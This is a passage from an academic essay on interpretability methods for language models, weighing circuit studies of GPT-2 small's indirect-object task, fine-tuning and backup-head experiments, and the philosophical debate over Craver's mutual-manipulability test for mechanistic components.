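Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, brought this method to language models. They gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The nurse said that" and divided the probability of "he" by the probability of "she". In their worked example, "he" got 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. They expressed the total effect as a proportion of the starting ratio:

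13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

To measure the indirect effect through a neuron, they left "nurse" in the prompt, set the neuron at that word to the value it takes when the word is "man", and recomputed the ratio.

The experiment used 2,873 sentences, made by putting 169 professions into 17 templates. The average total effect in GPT-2 small was about 112. In a copy with random weights it was 0.12, so the effect comes from training. In the trained model, the effect was far larger for professions stereotyped as female (129) than for those stereotyped as male (15).

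The attention-head experiment required sentences with two people, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The stereotypical continuation was "was caring" and the other was "was screaming", and the edit changed "she" to "he". Setting just 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads to their values on the altered prompt had as much effect as setting all 144. For neurons, setting 4% was enough to match the effect of setting all of them. These results are weaker evidence than they seem that the other components have no effect. Many heads reduced the effect, so a few strong heads can match the total for all 144 even when other heads also influence the output.

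The effects of neurons and heads also combined differently. In GPT-2 small, the indirect effects of neurons measured one at a time summed to 4.0, while changing all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. For heads, the sum of the separate effects was within 11.3% of the joint effect in all of the GPT-2 models.

Vig and colleagues measured direct effects for heads too, so their data bear on inhibition as well as stimulation. For the heads with the largest effects, the direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total. The total minus the direct effect was therefore close to the indirect effect, meaning that inhibition and stimulation gave similar results. The toy case shows that the two can differ.

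The contrast is the weak point because replacing "nurse" with "man" both removes a profession and adds a word that is male by definition. A neuron with a large indirect effect may therefore carry information about explicit gender and have little to do with the model's association between nurses and gender.

### The indirect-object circuit

Two years later Wang and colleagues extended this approach to the Mary-and-John sentences and found a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. They describe it as carrying out three steps: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the remaining name. Duplicate-token heads detect that the second "John" is a repeat. S-inhibition heads (S is for the subject, John) pass this information to the end of the sentence, where it reduces the name movers' attention to "John". The name movers then copy the name they attend to, "Mary", into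 the prediction.

They mainly used path patching. They replaced a head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, but only along the direct routes from that head to a chosen destination, and blocked the change from passing through other heads. The table shows how their experiments fit three of the four conditions. In a label such as 9.6, the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero.

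| Heads | Recording | Inhibition | Stimulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers (9.6, 9.9, 10.0) | On average, 0.59 of their attention went to the recipient's name | Patching a head's path to the logits caused a large drop | Not run on these heads alone |
| S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10) | On average, 0.51 of their attention went to the second "John" | Patching a head's path to the name movers caused a significant drop | Activations from a sentence with the roles reversed made the model favor "John" |
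| Duplicate-token heads (0.1, 3.0) | They attended from the second "John" to the first | Patching a head's path to the S-inhibition heads caused a significant drop | Run only jointly with another class of heads |

The best evidence is for the S-inhibition heads, where stimulation had a very clear effect. Wang and colleagues kept the original sentence, in which John gives, and set all four heads to the values they take on a version in which Mary gives. The logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

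They then asked what the heads were passing on. One possibility was the name to avoid, and another was the position to avoid. By reordering the names in the source sentence, they could reverse one signal and keep the other. Reversing only the position signal gave −0.99, and reversing only the name signal gave 1.77. A simple sum fits all six combinations they tried, with an average error of 7% of the normal score:

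logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

A signal is coded as 1 if it is the original and −1 if it is reversed. The name signal is coded as 0 if it comes from an unrelated name. The position of the first "John" matters more than the name itself.

For the name movers, the inhibition result depends on what the experimenter holds fixed. Patching their direct paths to the logits did a lot of damage. But when Wang and colleagues knocked out all three in the full model and let everything after them recompute, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. Craver and colleagues describe the same problem with kidneys. When one is removed, the other compensates, so the experiment detects no effect even though both were working. They don't treat such a result as evidence that the removed part was irrelevant.

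Wang and colleagues calculated from the weights what each name mover head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. The calculation shows what the heads would do if stimulated, but Wang and colleagues did not stimulate them in a running model. Zhang and Nanda later came closer to doing so when they restored single heads' original activations on altered prompts.

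Matching raises a subtler difficulty, which the table doesn't show. Its recordings measure a head's attention, meaning which tokens the head reads from, while the patches replace the head's output, meaning what it writes. The two can be matched only if attention and output are related. They are related in the name movers. Over 500 sentences, the more a head attended to a name, the more its output favored that name, with a correlation above 0.81.

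The connection is missing for the duplicate-token heads, although their attention is well documented. On random sequences of tokens, where meaning can't help, heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three that attended most to an earlier copy of the current token. Wang and colleagues supposed that the heads then write down the earlier copy's position, but say they didn't have time to check the weights for this.

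They have indirect evidence. They patched the duplicate-token heads together with the induction heads, which detect repetition by a different route, using sentences with an altered position signal. This caused a drop at least 88% as large as the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads. When they used sentences with different names in the same positions, the drop was less than 8% as large. So the two classes of heads together supply the position signal, but this doesn't show how much the duplicate-token heads could do alone. Removing the duplicate-token heads (plus a third, less clear-cut member, head 0.10) from the isolated circuit left a logit difference of only 0.60. The circuit therefore needs them, but this doesn't show that driving them would be enough.

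Wang and colleagues went beyond lesion-style experiments and directly patched the link from duplicate-token to S-inhibition heads, although *Case Study*, an online review of the evidence for the circuit, states that they did neither. Two narrower experiments are missing, one stimulating the name movers by themselves and one stimulating the duplicate-token heads without the induction heads.

### What later work has revised

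The three-step account has held up fairly well as a starting point. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, builds the position and name signals into its causal model of the task. It leaves open which of the four S-inhibition heads carry each signal, and searches every subset of them to find out.

The explanation of compensation has changed more. Wang and colleagues identified eight "backup name movers" that take over when the regular ones are removed (ablated), and guessed that the model had learned this from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) still defines these heads by what they do after an ablation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of this apparent self-repair isn't a response to damage.

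They put every way of overwriting a component on a single scale. Let m be the midpoint between the component's values on two contrasting prompts, Δ its value on the second prompt minus its value on the first, and v the value the experimenter imposes. The dose is

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

The dose is 1 when the component keeps its normal value, 0 at the midpoint, and −1 when it takes its value from the other prompt. Suppose a component has the value 2 on the original prompt and 6 on the other. Then the midpoint m and the difference Δ are both 4. Ablating the component by setting it to zero gives a dose of 2, which doubles the signal the experimenter meant to remove.

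This makes the matching condition somewhat more precise. Doses between −1 and 1 stay within the range that the two prompts produce. Patching from the contrasting prompt always gives a dose of −1, while ablating with zero or an average can give a dose inside or outside that range, depending on the prompts. The range also seems to matter in practice, because Ahmad and colleagues found that the responses of later components level off beyond −1.

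Within the range, they measured how much a later component contributes to the right answer as the dose to an earlier one changes. A spare part that switches on after damage should stay flat and then jump. What they mostly found was a straight line:

contribution = baseline + γλ

A negative γ means that the later component always opposes the earlier one's signal, so it contributes more as that signal weakens. They did most of this work on true-or-false judgments in four larger models, where lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at intermediate doses fairly well. Their intervention could reach ten heads in the GPT-2 small circuit, and seven of them followed the line, all with a negative slope.

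This fits an observation by Wang and colleagues. After they knocked out the name movers, the two negative name movers worked less strongly against the right answer, and one of them, 10.7, began to support it. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, heads like these are already active in every ordinary run, and a researcher can record their response to the prompt without first damaging the model. Three of the ten heads didn't follow the line, though, so some of the compensation may need another explanation.

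Other work has weakened the claim that these 26 heads are the circuit. When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average over three-name sentences, the circuit kept 87% of the normal logit difference. According to *Case Study*, Miller and colleagues found in 2024 that this figure drops below 50% under other methods of ablation, and Méloux and colleagues found in 2025 that circuits with different heads do about as well. Rai and colleagues' finding that circuits for this task don't carry over in both directions between variants of the sentence also weakens the claim.

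All of this is compatible with the S-inhibition heads being causally between the prompt and the prediction. Two different sets of heads could each keep most of the score when isolated, even if every head in both lies on a route that the intact model uses. Isolating a whole set is a different experiment from testing whether one head lies between the prompt and the prediction, and the change in logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16 doesn't depend on where anyone draws the circuit's boundary.

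## The objection that the behavior itself is left unchanged

Baumgartner and Casini accept that experiments can show a component to lie causally between an input and an output, as patching did for the S-inhibition heads. Their 2025 objection is that changing the input, which is all the top-down half of Craver and colleagues' method now requires, doesn't manipulate the phenomenon. As an argument, it runs:

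1. The phenomenon is a relation between an input condition and an output condition.
2. Changing the value of the input or the output doesn't change the relation between them.
3. A top-down experiment changes only those values.
4. So a top-down experiment doesn't manipulate the phenomenon.

Those who raise this objection use a worm as an example. Tapping the worm's head changes the input to its movement. To change the phenomenon itself, an experimenter would have to alter which movements follow which taps, for instance by rewiring the worm's brain.

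In Craver's 2007 test, the part and the whole each depended on the other, which is not how causes relate to effects. In the 2021 version, the component depends on the input and the output depends on the component, but neither dependence involves the whole. Baumgartner and Casini conclude that finding a mechanism's parts becomes the same task as finding the causes between an input and an output, which makes constitutive explanation a kind of causal explanation. They count this as a failure because Craver originally aimed to describe a relation different from causation.

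Naftali Weinberger had made a similar point about Harinen's analysis in *Mechanisms without mechanistic explanation* (2017). The paper begins with an ambiguity in what it means to intervene on a rat's maze-running. It could mean starting the rat off or changing something it does later, and a rat that starts the maze may not finish it. Harinen removed the ambiguity by replacing ψ with an input and an output. But a component is not part of the input or the output, so neither half of the revised test relates a part to a whole.

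A defender could answer that the whole is the entire chain from input to output. Weinberger replies that anyone can call a chain X → Y → Z "C". Y is then part of C, and neither causes the other, but naming the chain explains nothing that the arrows didn't already explain. Some wholes are explained non-causally by their parts, as an object's weight is explained by the weights of its pieces, but adding up weights is nothing like the organized activity that mechanisms are supposed to involve.

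### The premises applied to a transformer

The second premise is exactly true of a forward pass. Take the tiny model with two components again, and write its weights explicitly:

a = w₁x

y = w₂a

With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, the model computes y = 2x. Changing x from 1 to 3 changes y from 2 to 6, but y = 2x still holds. Changing GPT-2 small's prompt likewise leaves its mapping from inputs to outputs unchanged, because running a prompt doesn't change the weights. Tapping the worm can slightly change the relation between input and response as well as the input, because worms respond less and less to repeated taps. A prompt can change a transformer's mapping only if we count part of the prompt, such as an instruction, as part of the system.

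The third premise needs a correction. Replacing the second "John" with "Alice" changes the prompt, the prediction, and the activations in between, but not the weights. The argument still works, because the weights determine the relation between input and output. But anyone who thinks the behavior is what happens during a run can now point to the activations as something the experimenter changed.

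The argument also applies only to top-down experiments. If an experimenter holds a at 1 whatever the input, y is 2 for every x, and the relation y = 2x no longer holds. Similarly, zeroing an attention head on every prompt has the same effect as deleting the weights through which the head writes to the residual stream. So keeping an ablation in place changes the mapping, but changing the prompt doesn't. If the phenomenon is the mapping, only the bottom-up half of Craver's two-way test can change it.

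It is less clear whether the phenomenon is the mapping. The first premise fits much interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model handles a whole class of prompts. Some of what Craver and colleagues write can also fairly be read this way, since they describe the higher level as one of input-output relations. But they also describe ψ-ing as a process with a beginning and an end, and write that the causal transition from input to output "just is ψ".

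### Treating the phenomenon as an activity

On that second description, the phenomenon is the worm backing up on a particular occasion. Craver and colleagues compare a mechanism without its activities to a stopped clock, and they say they developed their account for particular events and left general claims for later work. A defender can therefore reject the first premise. The tap caused a reversal that wouldn't otherwise have happened, and in that sense the experimenter changed the phenomenon. The "Alice" prompt likewise stops GPT-2 small from picking out a recipient.

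Baumgartner and Casini answer this objection in a footnote, where they argue that Woodward's theory requires variables and doesn't apply to particular events, because each event occurs only once. They seem right.

But it doesn't follow that the phenomenon has to be a relation. A variable can also represent whether the activity occurs on a run, as O did for picking out the recipient, and the "Alice" edit changes O's value. Baumgartner and Casini's No De-Coupling account treats the phenomenon as a variable with instances in space and time, so they can hardly object to such variables in general. Their objection works only against someone who identifies the phenomenon with the input-output relation.

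However, if the phenomenon is the activity, as this reply holds, then the head's work is part of it, and the older argument about wholes and parts applies again. The head responds to the new tokens, and its response is part of the change in the activity. So a defender can truthfully say that the "Alice" prompt changed the model's behavior on that run, but she can't say that the head changed because the behavior did, which is the evidence the top-down half of the test was meant to supply.

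### Accepting that the experiments are causal

A defender could instead accept the conclusion and deny that it is a problem. Craver and colleagues already come close to accepting it by treating constitutive relevance as a kind of causal mediation. Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, goes further by arguing that the 2021 method reduces constitution to mediation, and that experiments on the action potential that meet its conditions establish mediation without requiring a further constitutive interpretation. She thinks this doesn't undermine mechanistic research, which gets its explanatory power from its methods for investigating complex causal structures at several scales.

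Weinberger gives an example of what those methods provide. Scientists develop a drug that lowers cholesterol but also raises blood pressure, and they suspect that it works better in people with high blood pressure. Whether they should develop a second drug to keep blood pressure down depends on the first drug's direct effect on cholesterol, with blood pressure held at its untreated level. If the direct effect is zero, the second drug would cancel the benefit of the first. By studying the variable in the middle, the scientists learn what would happen in circumstances they haven't yet created, whether or not they call blood pressure a "component".

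Most circuit researchers seem to want this. Wang and colleagues' formula gives the approximate logit difference when an experimenter reverses the position signal, the name signal, or both. Researchers can use it without deciding whether the S-inhibition heads constitute the behavior or merely mediate it.

Still, the causal reading loses the single relation between part and whole for which Craver's original test offered two kinds of evidence. Instead, a prompt contrast shows that the prompt affects a head, an ablation shows that the head affects the prediction, and these are separate links in a chain. The word "component" also loses much of its meaning. Weinberger deliberately chose an example that doesn't look like a mechanism, and he challenges the mechanists to say what excludes it. So much of a transformer lies on some route from the prompt to the prediction that a researcher who adopts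 the causal reading needs another reason to include 26 heads in a circuit and leave out the other 118.

### Training the behavior away

An experimenter can change the mapping by altering the weights, either by fine-tuning the model (training it further on texts she has chosen) or by editing particular weights directly.

*The Neuroscience Lens*, a page from the Mechanistic Validity project's online guide to evaluating claims about circuits, proposes fine-tuning as the proper top-down experiment. A bottom-up experiment ablates a component to see whether the behavior degrades, while a top-down one trains the behavior away to see whether the component changes. In the page's example, a researcher would fine-tune a model until it can no longer do the Mary-and-John task, then check whether the name movers have lost the structure that lets them copy names. According to the page, researchers rarely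 test this, although constitutive relevance requires it.

"Requires" overstates Craver's view, because he offered his conditions as sufficient. His top-down experiments also activate the whole system, for example by having a rat run a maze, rather than making the rat forget how to run it. But fine-tuning does answer Baumgartner and Casini's complaint, because when it succeeds, it changes which predictions the model makes for which prompts.

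*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* had already reported a similar experiment on GPT-2 small. The team generated 6,360 of the usual sentences, such as "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to Rebecca". They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these sentences and other copies on versions that ended with the wrong name.

| Last name in the training sentences | The model afterwards | The heads afterwards |
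|---|---|---|
| Rebecca (the right name) | Mean logit difference of 11.56 after three passes through the data | The original heads work more strongly, and some others join them |
| Mark (the giver) | Mean logit difference of −11.06 after five passes, down from 3.55 | Name movers promote the giver's name, and S-inhibition heads contribute almost nothing |
| A random name, such as Stephanie | The right name is only slightly ahead of unrelated names after three passes | Name movers stop copying the recipient's name |

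The negative name movers normally lower the recipient's score. When the training sentences ended with the giver's name, they also reversed and began to lower the giver's score, so they still counteracted the name movers.

To find where the change had occurred, the team ran the same sentences through the original model and the altered one, then copied attention patterns from the altered model into the original, one head at a time. The heads that made the most difference were mostly members of the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found. So the training reversed the behavior largely by changing heads that researchers had already identified by other methods, which is a fairly impressive result for the original circuit.

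Training of any kind might disturb these heads. As a control, the team trained another copy of the model on the same number of sentences such as "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Tim gave flowers to Rebecca", in which the giver's name appears only once and the final name is still correct. They found no significant change in the mechanisms.

In the random-name result, the altered model still gave the right answer on one sentence about John and Mary, but only narrowly. It gave "Mary" a logit of 21.70 and "Elizabeth", a name that appears nowhere in the sentence, 21.40, which makes "Mary" about 1.35 times as probable. The name movers no longer copied "Mary". The team traced this failure to the S-inhibition heads, which had begun to direct attention away from both names.

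This matters for the question in *The Neuroscience Lens*, which was about the name movers' own structure. A name mover could keep the weights it needs for copying and still fail to write "Mary" because earlier heads no longer direct its attention to her name. Recording what it writes on a set of sentences can't distinguish this failure from a loss of copying ability. A researcher would have to calculate from the weights what the head would write if it attended to the name, as Wang and colleagues did for the original model.

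It is also hard to know when a behavior is gone. *Position* (2026), a paper about attempts to make language models unlearn things, argues that a model's outputs can't settle this, because an ability may return when someone rephrases the question or trains the model a little more. When the team retrained their altered models on the correct sentences, the behavior soon came back. The retraining could have taught them the task again, so the recovery alone is weak evidence that the models had kept the ability. But the heads also returned to their old roles, which suggests that the models had kept much of what they needed for the task.

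### Different behavior from the same heads

Instruction tuning, which trains a model that merely continues text to follow requests, allows the same kind of comparison on a larger scale. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) compared Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-3-4B with their instruction-tuned versions. They used 764 prompts for Llama and Qwen and 870 for Gemma, each containing a false statement such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball". They counted how often the model's answer followed the statement rather than what the model had learned in training. In another condition, the same false claim appeared in a longer and more convincing passage.

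They also ranked the attention heads by how much a small change in each would move the model between the two answers. The last column of the table gives the overlap between the top-ranked heads before and after tuning, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. A value of 1 would mean the lists are identical.

| Model | Followed the short claim, before → after tuning | Followed the longer passage, before → after tuning | Overlap of leading heads |
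|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 67.5% → 26.3% | 98.3% → 95.4% | 0.74 |
| Qwen | 64.5% → 22.0% | 100% → 87.8% | 0.60 |
| Gemma | 87.0% → 36.9% | 99.7% → 99.2% | 0.82 |

The tuned models accepted a bare false claim much less often, but mostly the same heads mattered. Suppressing the five of these heads that most favored the prompt's claim made the untuned models follow it 31 to 83 percentage points less often, while suppressing five random heads from the later layers made almost no difference.

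Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning changes how strongly the existing heads count and doesn't build a new circuit. They have good evidence that the heads persist, but weaker evidence that the heads' strengths explain the new behavior. They scored each head from −1 (it favors the remembered answer) to +1 (it favors the prompt's answer). The average score moved by less than 0.05 in every family, and in one family it moved toward the prompt's answer. The overlap in heads was also about as high for the longer passages, where behavior hardly changed, as for the short claims, where it changed a lot. Among the top ten heads, the overlap ranged from 0.67 to 1.00 for the passages and from 0.67 to 0.82 for the short claims. So a list of the top heads isn't a sensitive way to detect what tuning did, and part of the change may have occurred elsewhere in the model.

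The heads a model relies on can also change while its behavior stays the same. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tracks which heads models use to match verbs to singular and plural subjects over the course of their original training. In Pythia-1b, two heads in layer 15 did nearly all of this matching early on. By step 18,000 a head in layer 13 had become the most important, and it remained so until the end of training. None of the models in the study had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 as at step 143,000, and the leading heads often changed after the behavior had settled.

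### Why changing the weights doesn't isolate the behavior

The tiny model shows why these results needn't match. It computes y = w₁w₂x, which is y = 2x with the original weights. Suppose an experimenter wants it to compute y = 6x instead.

| w₁ | w₂ | Mapping | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | y = 2x | a = x |
| 3 | 2 | y = 6x | a = 3x |
| 1 | 6 | y = 6x | a = x |
| 2 | 1 | y = 2x | a = 2x |

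The second and third rows give the model the same new mapping, but the first component changes in only one of them. In the last row, the component changes and the mapping doesn't. Yet the first component is part of the mechanism in every row, since the model has no other way to get from x to y. Whether it changes depends on which weight the experimenter adjusted, and we can't infer which weight that was from the change in the mapping.

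Fine-tuning usually adjusts weights throughout the model, including those of the heads under study. If a name mover head behaves differently afterwards, either its own weights changed or earlier parts of the model now send it something different. Either way, the experimenter did not change the mapping first and then see the head respond. She can set a mapping only by setting weights, just as she can set the process on a run only by setting what goes into it. Similarly, cutting the connection between a worm's touch neuron and a motor neuron changes how the worm responds to taps by changing its parts.

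Baumgartner and Casini would presumably agree, since they hold that nobody can carry out an ideal intervention on a whole with respect to its parts. They mention rewiring to illustrate what changing the phenomenon would mean and don't recommend it as a way to find components. The proposal to use fine-tuning for that purpose comes from *The Neuroscience Lens*.

In terms of y = f(w, x), a prompt contrast compares f(w, x₀) with f(w, x₁), and a before-and-after comparison compares f(w₀, x) with f(w₁, x). Each varies either the weights w or the input x and holds the other fixed. When the GPT-2 small team copied attention patterns from an altered model into the original, they measured an indirect effect, using new weights instead of a new prompt. This is a useful test of whether a particular round of training changed the behavior through a particular head, but another round of training could change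 the same behavior in a different way.

An experimenter might be able to make GPT-2 small prefer the giver's name on every sentence by fine-tuning only its last layer, layer 11. The three name movers are in layers 9 and 10, so their activations on each prompt would stay the same.

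## Parts that respond without mattering and parts that matter without responding

When an attention head's activation differs between two prompts, the difference between the prompts has reached that head, but this doesn't show whether the head affects the model's prediction. An unchanged activation doesn't show that the head is unnecessary either, because the head may be needed for the same computation on both prompts.

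### A network with five components

A network small enough to work out by hand shows how recording a component and intervening on it can give different answers. Let the input d be 0 or 1, which stand for the two prompts in a contrast. Components a, b, e₁ and e₂ each equal d, and component c is always 1. The output is

y = c × (a + max(e₁, e₂))

where max means the larger of the two numbers. When d is 1, y = 1 × (1 + 1) = 2, and when d is 0, y = 0. Component b doesn't appear in the formula, so it has no effect on the output.

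An experimenter who didn't know the formula could run three tests on each component: record it on both inputs, set it to 0 when d is 1, and set it to 1 when d is 0. These tests correspond to the recording, inhibition and stimulation experiments that Craver and colleagues combine.

| Component | Value when d goes from 0 to 1 | y after setting it to 0 when d = 1 (normally 2) | y after setting it to 1 when d = 0 (normally 0) |
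|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 → 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 0 → 1 | 2 | 0 |
| c | 1 → 1 | 0 | 0 |
| e₁ (or e₂) | 0 → 1 | 2 | 1 |

Only a passes all three tests. Recording can't distinguish a from b, since they always have the same value, and it misses c, without which the output is always 0. Setting components to 0 one at a time finds a and c but misses e₁ and e₂, although setting both to 0 at once would halve the output.

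Activation patching between the two runs would give the same results as the table for every component except c. Because c is 1 in both runs, patching it leaves y at 2. Showing that c matters requires setting it to a value it takes in neither run.

### Side effects

Component b is what Craver called a sterile effect in 2007. Baumgartner and Casini quote his example of blood flow in the brain, which changes when people perform a cognitive task. Craver excludes this change from the mechanism for the task because people could still perform the task if an experimenter prevented the change.

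Baumgartner and Casini object that Craver infers irrelevance from failure in one half of his test, which he can't do if the test only gives sufficient conditions for relevance. They are right about the logic, and the toy network shows that the inference is also risky in practice. Components b and e₁ both respond to the input, and removing either one makes no difference, but only b is a side effect. In this network, stimulation distinguishes them, because setting e₁ to 1 raises the output and setting b to 1 doesn't.

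A transformer's architecture alone guarantees that some activations are side effects. GPT-2 small predicts the recipient from the residual stream at the last position, "to". Each attention head reads earlier positions as they were at the start of its layer. Layer 11 is the last layer, so whatever its heads and MLP write at "gave", "a" or "drink" can't affect the prediction after "to".

If an experimenter replaces the second "John" with "Alice", the layer 11 activations at those three words will almost certainly change, because all three words come after the edited name. She could then overwrite all of those activations without changing the logit difference. They help determine what the model would predict after "gave" or after "drink", so they are side effects only in relation to the prediction she is measuring.

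### Standing conditions

A bicycle's bottom bracket holds the spindle that connects the two pedal arms. Craver and colleagues use it as an example of a component that their method can't detect. If someone removes the bracket or changes its shape, pedaling no longer moves the bicycle. But pedaling doesn't change the bracket, and acting on the bracket can't drive the bicycle forward the way turning the spindle can.

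Craver and colleagues call such structures standing conditions and say that every mechanism they know of has some. In the worm, for example, the touch neuron exists whether or not anyone taps the head. Top-down experiments miss standing conditions because these parts stay the same when the input changes, as the mechanism requires.

Baumgartner and Casini deny that the bracket lies causally between pedaling and moving, because pedaling has no effect on it. They compare it to the oxygen in a forest fire, which the fire needs but the match that starts it doesn't produce. If such standing conditions count as components anyway, so do gravity and moderate temperatures. Craver and colleagues can't easily exclude these by counting only standing conditions that are parts of the bicycle, because they gave up the requirement that a component be part of a larger acting thing.

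An experimenter studying a transformer can easily exclude gravity by considering only the activations in a forward pass. Many of these activations stay the same in any given contrast, such as those before the edited name in the "Alice" contrast, but the model still needs some of them. For instance, the name movers get "Mary" from the second position.

Wang and colleagues also include two "previous-token heads" in their circuit. At the word "went", these heads write information about the previous word, the first "John". The induction heads later use this information to detect the repetition. Because "went" comes before the edit, both heads have identical activations there on the "John" and "Alice" prompts. An experimenter who recorded them at that word would have no reason to include them in the circuit.

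The previous-token heads respond to other contrasts, such as the one with three unrelated names, which also changes the first "John". So they lie on a causal path from the prompt to the prediction, even by Baumgartner and Casini's standard, and are constant only in the "Alice" contrast. The fixed term Nanda found in GPT-2 small is a closer match for c, because it favors "John" over "Mary" regardless of the prompt.

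Researchers sometimes choose a contrast because it cancels out the parts that both conditions share. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, describe how neuroscientists look for brain regions that specialize in language by comparing people's responses to sentences and to lists of non-words. Visual regions should be about equally active in both conditions, so they drop out of the comparison even though reading depends on them. The comparison helps researchers study what is special about sentences, but the regions that remain are not the whole mechanism of reading.

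A comparison between tasks could hide much of a language model in the same way. Hanna and colleagues found circuits for ten tasks in each of five models, and every circuit included every MLP layer. Without the connections that all the circuits shared, the circuits shrank to half their size or less. These MLP layers aren't standing conditions within a task, because the search method, EAP-IG, scores only activations that change with the contrast. But an experimenter comparing one task with another might see little difference in them.

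A common way of checking circuits also overlooks components like c. Hanna and colleagues run the model on the original prompt but give everything outside the circuit its value from the contrasting prompt. They then calculate the circuit's faithfulness:

F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅)

Here m is the full model's score on the original prompt, m_∅ is its score on the contrasting prompt, and m_C is the score with only the circuit intact. Suppose someone proposes that the toy network's circuit consists of just a and e₁. With e₂ set to 0 and c at its usual 1, the output is 1 × (1 + max(1, 0)) = 2, so

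F = (2 − 0) / (2 − 0) = 1

The circuit gets a perfect score without c, because c has the value 1 on the contrasting input too. If the experimenter set everything outside the circuit to 0, the output would be 0 and she would discover that something was missing. The better check depends on what she wants to explain. She can leave out c if she is asking why the two inputs give different outputs, but not if she is asking how the network produces any output.

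### Redundancy and backup heads

Components e₁ and e₂ are like the two kidneys in Craver and colleagues' example, where removing one makes no difference because the other compensates.

Baumgartner and Casini reply that a standard causal test easily handles this case, because the experimenter can block one path and then test the other. In the toy network, she would set e₂ to 0, which leaves y at 2, and then set e₁ to 0 as well, which lowers y to 1.

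Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turned this idea into a way of finding GPT-2 small's eight backup name movers, which compensate for the loss of the three regular ones. On their sentences, ablating the regular name movers changed the logit difference by only 0.28, from a starting value of 2.57. Ablating them together with the backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

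For each remaining head, they measured how much ablating it changed the model's predictions, first in the intact model and then with the regular name movers already gone. They ranked the heads by

growth = effect with the name movers gone − effect in the intact model

In the toy network, with e₂ as the part already removed, e₁ has a growth of 1 − 0 = 1. Component b has a growth of 0 because removing it never matters. Components a and c also have a growth of 0, because removing either matters just as much with e₂ gone as with e₂ present. So the measure identifies substitutes for a particular part, but not components that are equally important whether or not that part is present.

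When Gong and colleagues compared a random backup head with a random other head, the backup ranked higher by growth about 94% of the time. The best attribution method that used only the intact model ranked the backup higher about 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths, the figure for growth fell to around 40%, so the result depends on which heads are missing and not just on how badly the model is disrupted.

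Finally, they removed the name movers but held the heads their method had selected at their original outputs. The logit difference dropped sharply. This is strong evidence that these heads compensate for the missing name movers, because the model lost much of its ability to recover when the heads' outputs were fixed.

A backup that did nothing until it was needed could be even harder to detect than a kidney. In another small network, e equals d, a spare component s equals max(0, d − e), and the output is e + s. When the network is intact, s is 0 on both inputs, so removing it doesn't change the output. But if e is set to 0 when d is 1, s becomes 1 and the output stays at 1.

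Here s fails both the recording test and the removal test, although the network relies on it whenever e fails. Forcing s to 1 would raise the output, but s never equals 1 in the intact network, so the experiment would violate the matching condition. Gong and colleagues prove more generally that a completely dormant backup can have the same activations, influence on the output and ablation effect as an irrelevant component, as long as the rest of the model is intact.

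The backup heads in GPT-2 small don't seem to be that dormant. Wang and colleagues found that four of the eight attend and write much as the regular name movers do. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes how the other compensating heads depend on the name movers. While the name movers are working, the negative heads attend more to the name and the backup heads attend less. Both kinds of head therefore respond to the name movers' output even in ordinary runs, which fits Ahmad and colleagues' argument that much self-repair isn't a response to damage.

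Compensation also occurs outside this circuit. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that many heads in later layers have some of their contribution restored after ablation, across several model families and sizes. The restoration is usually incomplete, so removing a head often has some effect. But the effect can be much smaller than the head's normal contribution, which makes it a poor measure of that contribution.

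### Units that respond to sentences

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) applied the neuroscientists' comparison between sentences and non-words to language models. They first recorded which parts of a model responded more to sentences, then ablated those parts to see whether they mattered.

They gave 18 models the same materials that neuroscientists use with human readers: 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words. The parts they recorded, which they call units, are the individual numbers in the residual stream after each layer. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per position, which makes 131,072 units. For each unit they calculated

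t = (mean on sentences − mean on non-words) / standard error of the difference

and selected the units with the highest values. In the Llama model, the top 1% is about 1,311 units.

In ten of the models, they then ablated between 0.125% and 1% of the units. As a control, they ablated the same number of units chosen at random from the rest of the model, in three separate draws. The table gives average scores on three benchmarks of grammar and language understanding for five of the models.

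| Model | Intact | Top 0.125% ablated | Top 1% ablated | Random 1% ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 70.98 | 68.88 | 58.00 | 68.76 |
| Gemma-2B | 69.70 | 45.43 | 38.21 | 60.25 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 77.74 | 54.88 | 40.98 | 76.01 |
| Llama-2-13B | 75.76 | 69.33 | 36.86 | 72.90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.05 | 75.43 | 55.88 | 76.09 |

In all ten models, ablating the selected units did far more damage than ablating random ones. With the top 1% ablated, models that normally continued "The quick brown fox" with the familiar phrase produced gibberish. On a separate set of materials, the selected units also responded more to sentences than to scrambled words, arithmetic or computer code.

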